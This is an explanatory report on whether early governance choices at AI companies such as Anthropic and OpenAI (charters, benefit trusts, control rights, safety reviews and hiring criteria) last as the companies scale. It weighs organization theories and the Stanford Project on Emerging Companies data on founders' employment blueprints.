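# Do founding-stage governance choices persist as AI startups scale?

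## What early AI companies decide, and what it means for a choice to last

A founding-stage governance choice is a decision about purpose, control, review or hiring that a company makes before or around its first large outside investment. Most startups settle these matters with standard legal documents. But the founders of several leading artificial intelligence companies doubted that the profit motive would keep a risky technology in check, according to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. So they wrote a public mission into the company's founding papers, or gave people with no financial stake a part in choosing its directors. It is an open question how much of this survives once a company has taken billions of dollars, hired thousands of people and sold shares to the public.

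Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the best-known cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 with an independent trust that can appoint four of its seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). The trust dates from 2023, two years after the company's founding, so its survival may not show that a founding choice lasted. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and in October 2025 converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit can still appoint and remove every director of the business, so the conversion may not count as a failure of the original choice. Using either case as evidence requires establishing what the founders chose, when they chose it, and what would count as that choice lasting.

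### Five kinds of choice

Founders first choose a legal form, which a company needs in order to exist, and a stated purpose. They pick a nonprofit, an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, and they may write a mission into the certificate of incorporation, or charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares, gives its charter purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Where a company states its purpose matters. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, had no legal force.

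Control rights are legal powers to elect or remove directors, amend the charter or block major decisions. Anthropic's trust holds one such right. Arrangements like this have almost no track record. In an abstract that LexBlog reprinted, the legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter count only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians of a mission could override profit-seeking investors, and they judge that experiment a failure.

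Written safety commitments are promises about how a company will build, test or withhold its systems. At the large AI companies, these are now mostly in a safety framework, which is a published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards, and who decides. A company can generally rewrite this policy without shareholder approval, so it is much easier to change than a charter.

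Review before training or release means that a person or body examines a model before the company proceeds. Reviewers may advise or decide, and one company can have both kinds. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, while the chief executive or a designated alternate makes the final decision on release. A separate committee of the nonprofit can order a halt.

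Hiring criteria are the least documented of the five. Founders may select for commitment to a mission as well as for skill, and some early recruits gave up money. Fan and Nguyen note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) that several researchers who joined OpenAI had turned down offers worth several times as much. Their source, a 2018 newspaper article, also reported that OpenAI's top researcher was paid more than $1.9 million in 2016. Someone can turn down a better offer and still be very well paid, so these stories are weak evidence of how a company selected its staff.

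### How a startup grows, and who gets a vote

A startup's first outside money is usually a seed round. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes it in its glossary (2024) as money from friends and family, wealthy individuals or early-stage funds, often in exchange for a loan that later turns into shares. Priced rounds follow, named Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. In each, the company and investors agree on a valuation, and the investors buy new shares at the price it implies.

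When a company issues new shares to an investor, every other shareholder owns a smaller percentage of it, which is called dilution. Suppose a company is worth $1 million before a funding round and an investor puts in $250,000. The company is then worth $1.25 million, so the investor owns 20% and the founders keep 80%. If new investors get 20% in each of four rounds, the founders end with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With one vote per share, they have lost their majority, even if no one intended that.

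Investors in these rounds mostly buy preferred stock. Founders and employees typically hold common stock, which carries ordinary votes and is paid last. Preferred stockholders get their money back first if someone buys the company (a liquidation preference), often have protection against dilution, and may have the right to elect particular directors or approve major transactions.

Board seats matter because directors hire and fire the chief executive and decide whether to sell the company. Fan and Nguyen trace three cases with very different outcomes. The investment firm Insight Partners put $29 million into the banking software company nCino in 2015 and received one board seat; by 2018 it held more than half the shares. At FairX, a startup building a futures exchange, an investor with about 15% of the equity and one of the three board seats opposed a sale to Coinbase, but the two co-founders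 on the board outvoted its director. At a struggling cloud-security startup, new investors agreed to put in money only if the earlier ones lost their preferred stock. The largest earlier investor's stake fell from 32% to 14%, and the new investors took control of the board. Early agreements about control can therefore be renegotiated whenever a company needs cash badly enough, whether they protect founders or investors.

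Startups also pay staff partly in equity, through stock options (a right to buy shares later at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (a promise of shares after a period of service). Equity helps with recruitment and gives employees a direct interest in the share price. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes much of the pressure on such companies to staff and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits. That motive is inferred, since the employees gave a different reason in their letter, accusing the board of undermining the mission.

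A startup's growth as a private company commonly ends in an acquisition or a stock market listing, also called an initial public offering. In an acquisition, a buyer takes control and can appoint its own directors. In a listing, the company registers its shares with the regulator, publishes detailed accounts and sells shares to the public. Both bring in owners who had no part in the founders' original agreement.

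### Nonprofit parents, public benefit corporations and unequal votes

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. A nonprofit parent controls a for-profit business, so that the business can sell equity while the parent chooses its directors. How well the parent can oversee the business depends largely on whether the two boards are really separate. Many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company it oversees. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill, in an interview with Stokel-Walker, treats this overlap as a weakness.

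A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which governs most of the PBCs relevant here, requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of its progress. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, which leaves the people the benefit is meant to reach without a claim. To sue, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

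PBC directors have wide discretion in balancing the three interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the first court ruling on their duties, issued on 29 July 2026. A private PBC short of capital agreed to a financing that would raise its investors' stake from roughly 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated it, alleging that they had not properly tested the market. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests, and it dismissed the case. It relied on a provision that protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would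 approve it.

So the form lets directors put a mission ahead of money but does little to make them do so. A company can also leave the form fairly easily. In 2020, Delaware stopped requiring a shareholder supermajority to convert into or out of PBC status, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Unless the charter sets a higher threshold or someone else holds a blocking vote, a willing board and a majority of shareholders can turn the company back into an ordinary corporation.

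Stock with unequal votes, often called dual-class stock, separates voting power from financial ownership. SpaceX, for example, listed in June 2026 with one vote on each share sold to the public and ten on each share held by insiders. Elon Musk has more than 80% of the votes and about 42% of the claim on profits, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). Adams and Ferreira find that the proportion of US companies listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025, with the recent growth concentrated in venture-backed, founder-led technology companies. They find no evidence that chief executives of these companies stay in office longer.

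Unequal voting rights protect whoever holds the extra votes, so when founders hold them, the mission is safe only as long as the founders want to keep it. Anthropic combines unequal voting rights with its trust. A single share gives a company of its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust's own class of stock elects the board majority.

### Lasting on paper and lasting in practice

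Formal persistence means that a structure or rule still exists on paper, while working persistence means that it still changes what the company does when following it requires giving up something the company wants. A rule can stop having this effect without anyone repealing it.

Halden AI, an invented company, has fourteen employees. Its founders set up a five-person review board, with three members from outside the company, and adopt a rule that no new model goes on sale until the board has studied the test results and voted. In the second year the board holds a model back for six weeks while engineers repair a fault, and Halden loses a customer because of the delay. Five years later Halden has 900 employees. The board still meets, and the wording of the rule hasn't changed. But product managers now label most models "updates", which the rule doesn't cover, and for the rest the board receives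 the test results two days before a launch date that the company has already announced. The board has approved all eleven launches it has voted on. It has formal persistence but has lost working persistence, because Halden would ship the same models on the same days without it.

The eleven approvals alone would prove little. Engineers who expect a strict board may fix faults before the board sees them, so even an effective board might approve everything. Settling the matter requires a case where the rule conflicted with the company's commercial interest. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor whom ABC News interviewed about Anthropic's listing, likewise says the real test comes when public benefit becomes expensive. Conversely, a company might delete a rule but continue to follow it in practice.

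Halden *bypassed* its choice. It would have *abandoned* the choice by dissolving the board, and *amended* it by, say, turning the vote into advice. It would have *strengthened* the choice if the founders had moved the rule from a policy document into the charter, where only a shareholder vote could remove it. Real changes are often harder to classify. The founders' 50.1% vote at Anthropic shields the company from outside shareholders on many questions but also gives its managers more power, so whether it strengthens the original design depends on whether that design was meant to guard against outside shareholders or managers.

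Outsiders can spot an abandoned or amended choice by comparing documents, but a bypassed one leaves few public traces. Companies do not have to disclose much about how they govern themselves, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker. A study that relies on charters and published policies will therefore tend to overstate how much has lasted.

### Dating a choice

AI companies adopted many of their best-known safety structures years after they were founded. Anthropic was founded in 2021 (Michigan Public, *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*, 2026) and OpenAI in 2015.

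| Structure | Company founded | Structure adopted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit form | 2015 | 2015 | Founding-stage choice |
| OpenAI safety committee's explicit power to halt a release | 2015 | October 2025 | Later addition |
| Anthropic's public benefit purpose | 2021 | 2021 | Founding-stage choice |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2021 | 2023 | Later addition |
| Anthropic founders' 50.1% vote | 2021 | November 2026 | Later addition |

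The survival of a governance structure added after founding is not direct evidence that founding choices persist. It may even be evidence that they don't, if the company added the new structure because the old one was too weak. Outside AI, the software company Veeva listed in 2013 as a conventional corporation and became a PBC only in 2021, so its current legal form is not evidence that PBC status survives a listing.

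A single governance structure can also have several relevant dates. Anthropic created its trust in 2023 but phased in the trust's power over the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicted that the trust would gain control by the end of 2025. Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan's appointment to the board gave trust-appointed directors a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates the appointment to 14 April 2026. By early October, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026). That left three trust appointees and three other directors, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

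## Theories of why early choices last and why they erode

Organization theorists disagree about how far organizations can change their basic features. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, list six main debates in the field, including whether new organizational forms appear because organizations adapt from within or because the environment selects among them. If companies adapt, a founding choice can disappear while the company survives. If new forms arise mainly through selection, companies seldom change their founding choices, and those with unsuitable choices fail. A researcher who looked only at survivors would then find many old choices intact and might wrongly conclude that such choices carry little risk.

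### Imprinting

The idea that organizations keep features from their founding goes back to a 1965 chapter by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who asked why types of organization that arose in different periods still look different. Founders can build only with what their society offers at the time. The podcast summary in Talking About Organizations' *104* lists economic and technical conditions, the elites who control resources, and the labor market among the influences on a new type of organization.

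*Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), a reissued part of Stinchcombe's chapter, gives urban construction as an example of an industry that kept its early form. Its specialized craftsmen, subcontractors, craft unions and direct contracts with customers developed in European cities before the industrial revolution. They depended on dense settlement, enforceable contracts and wage workers who could move between employers, which agrarian societies mostly lacked. The form lasted partly because it suits building work and partly because of tradition and vested interest. Stinchcombe's chapter also allows for a third reason, that an organization facing little competition can survive without being better than the alternatives.

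These reasons have different implications for AI companies. If a safety review lasts because customers will pay for it, imprinting isn't needed to explain why, and the review will probably end if customers lose interest. Tradition and vested interest could keep it going longer. Weak competition is unlikely to protect early choices at the leading AI companies, because they compete hard for customers, staff and computing power.

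Stinchcombe also argued that new forms of organization are especially likely to fail, a disadvantage known as the liability of newness. Their members have to learn unfamiliar roles and work out whom they can rely on. A trust that picks a company's directors has this problem even if the rest of the company is conventional, because trustees, managers and investors have few precedents to follow.

Stinchcombe was writing about whole types of organization and the societies that produced them, so applying his argument to one company's charter is a stretch. An AI startup in San Francisco takes venture capital, stock options and rapid hiring from its surroundings, along with any worries about dangerous AI. If the surroundings have the most lasting influence, the argument may even imply that the conventional parts of the company will last best, and it gives no particular reason to expect an unusual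 governance structure to survive.

In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research that had followed and defined imprinting in three parts. Favero, Finotto and Moretti (2016) adopt the same definition in *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting*. First, the organization goes through a brief sensitive period in which it is unusually open to influence. Second, it develops features during that period that reflect its environment. Third, those features persist despite significant changes in the environment. A company that keeps its public benefit charter while its investors are happy with the charter has not yet met the third condition.

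Marquis and Tilcsik distinguish imprinting, in which a short formative period has lasting effects, from path dependence, in which an early step, perhaps an accidental one, makes further steps in the same direction easier until the sequence is hard to reverse. If Halden AI, the invented company with a review board, keeps the board because it has spent five years writing contracts, software and job descriptions around the board's vote, that is path dependence, because the explanation lies in what happened after the founding. It would be imprinting if Halden had set up the board at a time of public alarm about AI and staff still regarded a vote as the normal way to launch a model after the alarm had passed. A real company could easily show both.

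Imprints are not always permanent, and Favero and colleagues identify four possible outcomes in the literature. An imprint may persist, sometimes with a new function. It may grow stronger as the organization commits itself further. It may decay, for instance after a change of management or a run of poor results. It may also combine with a later imprint into something different, because sensitive periods recur. A merger or a stock market listing can start a new sensitive period, in which the company absorbs what investors, regulators and rivals expect at the time.

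This flexibility makes the theory hard to test. If an imprint can last, strengthen, fade or change, every outcome fits the theory, and a researcher can label any moment of change a sensitive period after the fact. Favero and colleagues write that the concept rests on "shaky grounds" because most studies relate founding conditions to later outcomes without examining how one led to the other. They want researchers to follow the people involved. In their account, founders spread their own view of what the company is for and resist alternatives, while other people promote rival views. Both sides reinterpret the company's past to win support.

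*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that a former OpenAI director defended the November 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman as serving the nonprofit mission, while employees who wanted him back accused the board of undermining it. A founding purpose can thus last as something both sides appeal to, yet do little to settle their dispute.

Founders may also be able to influence what gets imprinted. Bryant (2014), in *Imprinting by Design*, argues that a founding team builds up a shared memory of its own history, which guides the company's goals and norms, and that founders can partly manage how this memory forms. Bryant offers a model but no new data, and wants founders to use it to make their companies more adaptable. Bryant warns that imprinting can be harmful because founders' goals and values may restrict "the evolution of mature governance". Founders of a mission-driven company may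 want that restriction, for example to keep a safety rule in place for twenty years.

### Structural inertia

In 1984, Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed a different reason for persistence. They argued that customers, investors and regulators favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do both, an organization has to keep reproducing the same roles and routines, which also makes it hard to change. Organizations that can't do this fail more often, so selection tends to leave the inert ones. The theory holds that inertia increases with age. The effect of size is less certain, although in the version that Kelly and Amburgey (1991) diagram, inertia increases with size too. If that is right, growth should protect founding choices, contrary to the common assumption that it weakens them.

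Pressure to be accountable is strongest where products carry serious risk. In Kelly and Amburgey's example of medicine, society wants a licensed doctor to treat the sick by accepted procedures, and may care less whether the patient recovers completely. AI companies that sell risky products should therefore find it hard to drop a documented safety review. But outsiders can check and reward only compliance with the procedure, so the same pressure could keep a review in place for years after it stopped affecting any decision.

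Hannan and Freeman ranked four core features from hardest to easiest to change:

1. mission
2. form of authority
3. core technology, including employees' skills
4. marketing strategy, meaning how the organization deals with outsiders

To illustrate what counts as core, they used the example of a university, which changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extremely difficult to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. Hannan later abandoned the idea that these four features form a fixed core. The list still offers a useful prediction, which is that a company's purpose and the way it assigns authority should outlast its policies toward customers and the public.

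There are two explanations for why changing the core is dangerous. The first is that it disrupts routines. Reorganizing takes time and money, work becomes less reliable, and the company misses opportunities in the meantime. The second is that it violates expectations. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) argue that people inside and outside an organization have settled beliefs about what it is, and that a change which contradicts those beliefs confuses and often angers them. Earlier studies of newspapers, wineries, airlines and radio stations mostly emphasized routines, and Hannan and colleagues point out that these studies cannot show whether the changes contradicted anyone's beliefs about the organization.

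Which explanation is correct matters a good deal for AI companies. Moving the power to appoint directors from a nonprofit to investors barely changes an engineer's daily work, so the disruption to routines does almost nothing to prevent the move. The nonprofit's power is secure only if enough people see it as part of the company's identity. A release review, however, is itself a routine, and removing it means changing schedules, job descriptions and approval systems.

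Hannan and colleagues think employees' beliefs about an organization depend above all on the terms of their relationship with it: how it selects people, what keeps them there and how it controls their work. They write that senior leadership, legal ownership and financial structure regularly change without compromising an organization's identity. This fits poorly with the 1984 ranking, which puts form of authority second. If they are right, nonprofit parents and trusts are among the easier things to change, and hiring criteria among the hardest. They tested part of this on young technology companies in Silicon Valley, where staff who disliked a change could easily find other jobs, as skilled AI researchers can now.

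Ownership can still become part of an organization's identity when an audience cares about it. Hannan and colleagues mention American microbreweries, which lose that standing if a large industrial brewer owns them, whatever their beer is like. An AI company's nonprofit parent would be similarly protected if researchers refused to work for the company without that parent.

Inertia theorists claim that organizations seldom change core features and that they are more likely to fail when they do. Evidence that such changes are dangerous does not show that they are rare, since a company might rewrite its purpose and suffer badly for it.

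### Dependence on suppliers and imitation of rivals

Other theorists locate the cause of change outside the organization. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Organizations don't produce everything they need, so they must satisfy the people who control the rest. A supplier has more power when the resource is more important, when the supplier has more freedom to decide who gets it, and when there are fewer other sources. Managers can reduce their dependence by finding other suppliers or building up reserves. When neither is possible, they give up some control in exchange for the resource.

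A company that trains large AI models scores high on all three conditions. It needs more computing power than it can usually pay for in cash, and a handful of companies can supply it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Altman told an interviewer OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. On this theory, whether a governance choice survives depends little on the founders' intentions and mostly on whether it interferes with a crucial supplier's interests and whether the company can turn to another supplier. Changes should cluster around times when a company badly needs resources, as they did at the cloud-security startup whose new investors took over the board when it ran short of money. A company with several competing suppliers should keep more of its original structure than a company with only one.

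But suppliers can also depend on their AI partners. Microsoft's shares fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke, and Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value as its investors worried that it was falling behind in AI. A supplier that needs its AI partner this much may have to accept a governance structure it dislikes.

A founding choice can also erode because organizations in the same field come to resemble one another, even when no supplier objects to the choice. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that this happens for three reasons. Governments and funders require certain structures. Managers who are unsure what works copy organizations that seem successful. Lawyers, executives and other professionals take similar ideas from job to job. A structure can spread in these ways without performing better, as long as it looks normal or respectable.

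AI companies are uncertain about what works, so copying should be common. If a rival prospers after releasing models faster with a lighter review, managers have a reason to lighten their own, even though the rival may have prospered for unrelated reasons. But imitation can also spread unusual choices. OpenAI became more like Anthropic when it turned its for-profit business into a PBC, the form Anthropic already had. OpenAI's managers might have copied a respectable form, or investors and officials might have pushed them toward it, and we can't tell which from the resemblance alone.

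The same theory can also explain persistence. In Hannan and colleagues' summary, founders draw on the templates their culture offers, partly because this makes the organization legitimate and partly because they have trouble imagining anything else. Once people take a template for granted, they stop thinking of it as a choice. An unusual governance structure lacks this protection at first and gains it only if enough other companies adopt something similar.

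### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, assume that shareholders care about more than money. They describe how a company can still end up acting as if its shareholders cared only about money, a process they call "amoral drift." It works through a takeover bid, in which a bidder offers to buy the company at a premium and make it more profitable by doing something harmful. Each shareholder weighs the premium against the harm, but counts the harm only to the extent that their own decision affects the outcome.

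Suppose a bidder offers $110 a share for a company with one million shares worth $100 each, and the bidder's plan would do $30 million of harm to other people. Each owner gives a dollar of harm to others half the weight of a dollar of their own gain. A sole owner would gain $10 million by selling but count the harm as $15 million, so they would refuse. If thousands of people with the same values owned the company instead, an owner with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. If the chance that those shares decide the outcome is 1 in 100,000, that owner would count the harm as only $150, so they would sell, as would nearly all the others.

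Directors who expect a takeover bid may adopt the harmful strategy themselves, so that no bidder can offer more. Many also believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, so the drift can happen even without a bidder. A founder can resist it with charter provisions that ban the harmful activity, shares with unequal votes, or a board like that of a charitable foundation. All of these take power away from ordinary shareholders. Hart and Zingales also favor letting shareholders vote on company policy, because in their model shareholders have sound values but nobody asks about them.

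*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the theory to private AI companies, which have no scattered public shareholders who might sell to a hostile bidder. It finds that the main threat comes instead from employees and suppliers paid partly in equity, the most important of whom are known in the chapter as "superstakeholders". Startups can't afford to pay scarce researchers or computing suppliers fully in cash and have trouble borrowing from banks, so they offer a share of future profits.

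Employees paid only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company, because they could lose their jobs if a risky strategy fails. Suppliers waiting for payment also have reason to prefer stability. With a large equity stake, either group may prefer the risky strategy, because they would share in the gains if it succeeds. AI researchers have even less reason for caution, because they can find another job quickly.

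Employees and suppliers of computing power also have leverage that ordinary shareholders lack. A shareholder can vote, sue or sell, and the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic limit how far voting and suing can influence the board. No charter provision prevents employees from leaving or a supplier from withholding computing power. The chapter argues that these companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" by guarding against shareholders while giving equity to those they cannot operate without.

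The main evidence is the attempt to remove Altman. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $29 billion, and a planned sale of employees' shares, completed in February 2024, valued it at $80 billion. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares, and some considered marking the equity down to zero. The board gave in after Microsoft, an investor and OpenAI's main computing supplier, promised jobs to all of the company's employees, which made their threat to leave credible.

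This is one case, and the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened. Resource dependence could also explain the events without equity. Several hundred researchers with scarce skills could have forced the board to give in even if they were paid only salaries, and they might have acted out of loyalty to Altman or fear that the company would collapse. Equity explains why such people would push toward profit, but they would win because their skills are scarce. Separating the two explanations would require disputes in which staff with large stakes defended a costly safety measure, or staff with almost no equity pressed for a faster launch.

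In Hannan and colleagues' argument about identity, the same employees help preserve the mission instead. If people joined a company for its mission, an attempt to weaken it violates their expectations, and the risk that they will leave gives managers a reason to keep it. The theories differ on how employees will use their power, which probably depends on whom the company hired and how it pays them.

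One remedy the chapter considers is granting performance share units, which pay out more shares if the company meets safety goals over about three years. But safety is hard to measure, a board that has itself drifted could adjust the measurements, and some dangers may appear only decades later. Another remedy is to raise money through debt tied to the company's mission and pay staff and suppliers in cash. One proposed type of bond needs no repayment if the company achieves its social goals. A second type pays low interest but turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's shares. Both bonds depend on investors who will accept a lower return, and few such investors can supply as much money as AI companies need.

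A listing brings back the threat that Hart and Zingales first described, a hostile bid, because the company's shares are then spread among many public shareholders. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on general matters, so a hostile bid there is unlikely to succeed. But a listing also gives employees' shares a public price, so staff can quickly see how investors react to a delayed release.

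Whether a founding choice lasted is a separate question from whether it should have. *Anchors Aweigh*, a management article on mission drift, observes that studies of the subject tend to imply that drift is undesirable. But a nonprofit that can't raise enough money to do useful safety research might serve its purpose better after changing its form.

### Predictions for the five kinds of choice

None of these theories was designed for AI companies, and each is loose enough to explain most outcomes after the fact. The predictions below are inferences from the theories, and they are specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong.

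| Founding-stage choice | If early choices resist change | If suppliers, rivals and equity holders prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form and purpose | The purpose still decides costly cases, and companies that change it face serious internal conflict | The form changes once it limits fundraising; the purpose may keep its wording but lose its effect |
| Control rights | Holders keep their powers through large financings and can use them against investors and staff | Powers pass to whoever supplies scarce money or computing, or holders back down under threat |
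| Written safety commitments | Companies keep expensive promises after rivals drop theirs | Companies weaken promises soon after rivals do, and their policies become more alike |
| Review before training or release | Reviews grow more entrenched with age and still delay valuable products | Reviews continue, but stop causing delays as the money at stake rises |
| Hiring criteria | Commitment to the mission remains a condition of hiring during rapid growth, and dropping it drives early staff away | Skill and availability displace commitment as hiring speeds up, and few people leave over it |

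The theories of persistence also disagree. Hannan and Freeman's ranking implies that purpose and control should outlast safety policies, while the later account by Hannan and colleagues implies that hiring criteria should outlast legal ownership. The later account would be better supported if AI companies often rearranged their ownership without losing many staff but lost many people when they changed whom they hire and why. Safety policies are a weak test of inertia because they resemble marketing strategy, the easiest of the four core features to change. Frequent rewriting of them would count against Hannan and Freeman's theory only if a company had made safety its whole identity.

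The timing of governance changes offers another way to test these theories. Imprinting implies that changes should cluster around sensitive periods such as mergers and stock market listings. Resource dependence implies that they should come when a company is short of money or computing power, and imitation that they should follow a rival's move. Amoral drift should produce more gradual change, which speeds up as employees' equity gains value. A listing does little to separate these explanations because it is a sensitive period that also raises a large sum and lets employees sell much more of their equity. Private financing rounds with no merger or listing around the same time are more informative, as are acquisitions of companies that did not need the cash.

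## The Stanford study of young technology companies

The best-known data on whether founders' early decisions last come from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which the sociologists James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994. The researchers asked founders how they had meant to hire and manage people, asked the current chief executives the same questions, and compared the answers. They also followed the companies through the late-1990s technology boom and into the crash. The project concerns employment, so it bears most directly on hiring criteria and only indirectly on boards, charters and safety reviews.

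### How the researchers chose and followed the companies

The researchers wanted companies young enough for founders to remember the beginning and large enough to need some system for managing staff, so they chose Silicon Valley companies at most ten years old with at least ten employees, in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes how they recruited the companies. Two commercial directories listed 676 suitable companies in 1994. The team wrote to 250, and 109 agreed to take part. After the team added new directory entries in 1995 and some very young companies from the business press, 173 of the 376 companies approached (46%) had agreed. A few more joined later. Hannan and colleagues (2006) report the fullest results and had usable interviews with both founder and chief executive for 156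 companies.

The companies in the study were small compared with today's leading AI companies. Their median size in 1996 was 89 employees, with a range from 9 to 2,042, according to course slides from MIT Sloan School of Management's *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*. The sample deliberately overrepresented large companies and young ones, so its averages don't describe Silicon Valley as a whole.

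At each company, a trained student interviewed the chief executive, who named the founder best able to describe the company's origins. The founder's interview usually took about an hour and included an open question about whether the founder had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. The chief executive answered a similar question about the present. The researchers then searched public records until June 2001 for failures, acquisitions, stock market listings and share prices.

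Hannan and colleagues compared the blueprints only once, when a typical company was about six years old. The later records show what happened to each company, but not whether its blueprint changed again. We therefore can't tell from the project whether a founder's approach survived a listing that came after the interviews.

### Three dimensions and five blueprints

An employment blueprint is a founder's set of assumptions about why people stay, how to select them and how to control their work. The researchers had no fixed list of blueprints when they began. They read the interview transcripts and found that the answers differed on three dimensions:

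- **Attachment:** people stay because they feel they belong (which the researchers call "love"), because the work is interesting, or for the money.
- **Selection:** the company hires for skills it needs now, for long-term potential, or for fit with its values and existing staff.
- **Control:** the company relies on colleagues and shared culture, on professional standards, on formal procedures, or on direct supervision by the boss.

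These options allow 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, but Burton (2001) found in *The Company They Keep* that five of them covered 88 of 154 companies (57%).

| Blueprint | Why people stay | Whom the company hires | How it controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Interesting work | People with high potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills needed now | Colleagues and culture |
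| Commitment | Belonging | People who fit | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills needed now | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills needed now | Direct supervision |

Each blueprint resembles something founders already knew. The star blueprint is like a university laboratory. In medical technology and research, 42% of founders used it or something very close to it, compared with under 2% elsewhere. The commitment blueprint is like a family, and Hewlett-Packard was its local model. One founder who used it wanted a company that people "would only leave when they retire."

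The commitment blueprint is the nearest equivalent to hiring for a mission, but the two differ. A founder who hired for fit wanted recruits who shared the company's values and would get on with the people already there. Those values might have nothing to do with a public benefit, and they could change while the company kept hiring for fit.

Two researchers coded each interview separately and agreed in the large majority of cases. When a founder or chief executive gave no clear priority, they assigned skills, interesting work and control by colleagues, which together make up the engineering blueprint. This rule probably inflates the number of companies classed as engineering. It could also overstate persistence, because a founder and a chief executive who were both vague would appear to agree.

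### How many blueprints lasted

In 94 of the 156 companies (60%), the chief executive's blueprint was of the same type as the founder's.

| Founder's blueprint | Companies | Same type under the current chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Star | 13 | 6 (46%) |
| Engineering | 49 | 25 (51%) |
| Bureaucracy | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Autocracy | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Other combinations | 70 | 48 (69%) |
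| All | 156 | 94 (60%) |

The founder's and chief executive's types matched at 94 companies, compared with about 46 expected if the two were unrelated, given how common each type was. But just over half of the 94 matches come from "other combinations", a leftover category that groups very different blueprints. Among founders with one of the five named types, 46 of 86 (53%) had a chief executive with the same type.

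Elsewhere in the paper, Hannan and colleagues code 75 companies as having changed their blueprint, although the table implies only 62. They don't explain the difference, but 13 companies probably moved from one unnamed combination to another. The table would count them as unchanged because they stayed in the leftover category, while the statistical analysis would count them as changed. Using the stricter count of 75 changes, 81 of 156 companies (52%) kept the founder's blueprint.

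Earlier results from the project rank the stability of the types differently. Hannan, Burton and Baron studied the first 100 companies in *Inertia and Change in the Early Years* (1996) and found the star and commitment models less stable than the engineering model and a "factory" model that they later dropped. In the 2006 table, star is still slightly less stable than engineering, but commitment is more stable. *Labor Pains* likewise describes commitment and bureaucracy as the most persistent, while the MIT slides list star and commitment as more likely to change.

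Some of the disagreement between these papers may come from the team changing its categories and adding companies, and the rest could come from small numbers. With 11 commitment companies, one company changes the result by nine percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval around 7 out of 11 runs from about 31% to 89%. The data are not enough to determine whether companies that hire for fit keep their approach longer than companies that hire for skill.

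### New leaders and growing formality

Companies that had brought in a chief executive from outside changed their blueprints far more often than those that hadn't. Hannan and colleagues' figures imply that 42 of the 60 companies with an outside chief executive (70%) changed their blueprint, compared with 33 of the other 96 (34%). Baron and colleagues found a similar gap. Among companies still run by a founder, 64% had changed on none of the three dimensions, compared with 24% of companies whose chief executive wasn't a founder.

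So a founder's approach seems much more likely to last if the founder stays. The gap may overstate this, because a founder who was still chief executive may have answered both sets of questions and would tend to give consistent answers. A board may also hire an outsider because it wants a different approach, in which case the new chief executive is carrying out a change that the board started.

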